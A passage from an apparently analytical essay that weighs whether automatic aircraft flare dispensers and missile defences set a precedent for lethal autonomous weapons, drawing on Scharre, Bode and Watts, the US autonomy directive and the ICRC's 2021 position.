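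The US delegation went further in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The delegation used existing military practice to argue that autonomous functions can reduce civilian deaths, and listed a reduced need to fire immediately in self-defence among the benefits. The argument is about weapons in general, but flares would be a good example, since a crew with a working decoy has less reason to shoot back.

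People who see this record as a precedent can argue that a lethal autonomous weapon differs from these systems only in degree, because all of them act on criteria that people wrote earlier. They can also argue that if militaries have managed this safely with ships' guns, they could carefully extend it to other weapons. Scharre does not go that far in *Army of None*, which also treats the Patriot shootdowns as a warning about what happens when an automated weapon fails. One of his main concerns is that an unsupervised weapon could repeat the same mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

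Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of system. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines 28 air defence systems and several disasters, including the Patriot shootdowns and the airliners destroyed by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and by Iran in 2020. It found that militaries had gradually added automated functions over decades, and that operators had been reduced to supervising machines they had little ability to question. This level of human control became normal through use, without any government deciding it was acceptable, and Bode and Watts fear that it now serves as the standard for newer weapons.

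They argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's decision instead of simply trusting it. They do not discuss aircraft decoys, but a Chinook crew with the dispenser in AUTO would fail to meet at least the last condition for an individual release, because the dispenser releases the flares before anyone can examine the alarm.

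Defenders of automation reasonably reply that at short range, a crew that stops to check the alarm gets no protection, so the only real choice is whether to switch the system on. Human approval does not always prevent mistakes either, since a Patriot crew approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew. The British inquiry's remedies would help whether or not a person approves the launch.

This reply shows that automatic defence can be justified, but Bode and Watts are mainly concerned with how the justification spreads to other cases. The two versions of the US directive provide a small test of their claim. The 2012 version exempted supervised defence of crewed platforms and installations, but platform defences had to be on board. The 2023 version added networked defence and an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, where no crew's life is at stake. The exemption did grow, as Bode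 and Watts would expect, but not by much, and it still covers only weapons aimed at materiel.

That limit is also the basis for arguing that defence against missiles is irrelevant as a precedent for choosing human targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a similar view in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It recommended banning those that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and regulating all others, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's examples of existing systems include ships' defences against missiles, but its position does not address flares. A missile in flight is always a legitimate target, but a person may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and recognising this takes judgement that missile warning does not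 require.

Supporters of the precedent can answer that the line between objects and people is less clear than this suggests. Patriot's targets all appeared as objects on a screen, but two of them had people inside. The ICRC would presumably reply that such systems need limits on where and for how long they operate, which its position also recommends. For flares, though, the argument against the precedent is very strong, because a dispenser never selects a person.

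The strongest reason to connect the two cases anyway is that an air force could go from releasing decoys automatically to using force automatically with the same dispenser. The Smart D2, for example, can carry interceptors as well as flares. The air force would load a different cartridge and a new mission data file, and the crew's mode switch would stay in the same position.
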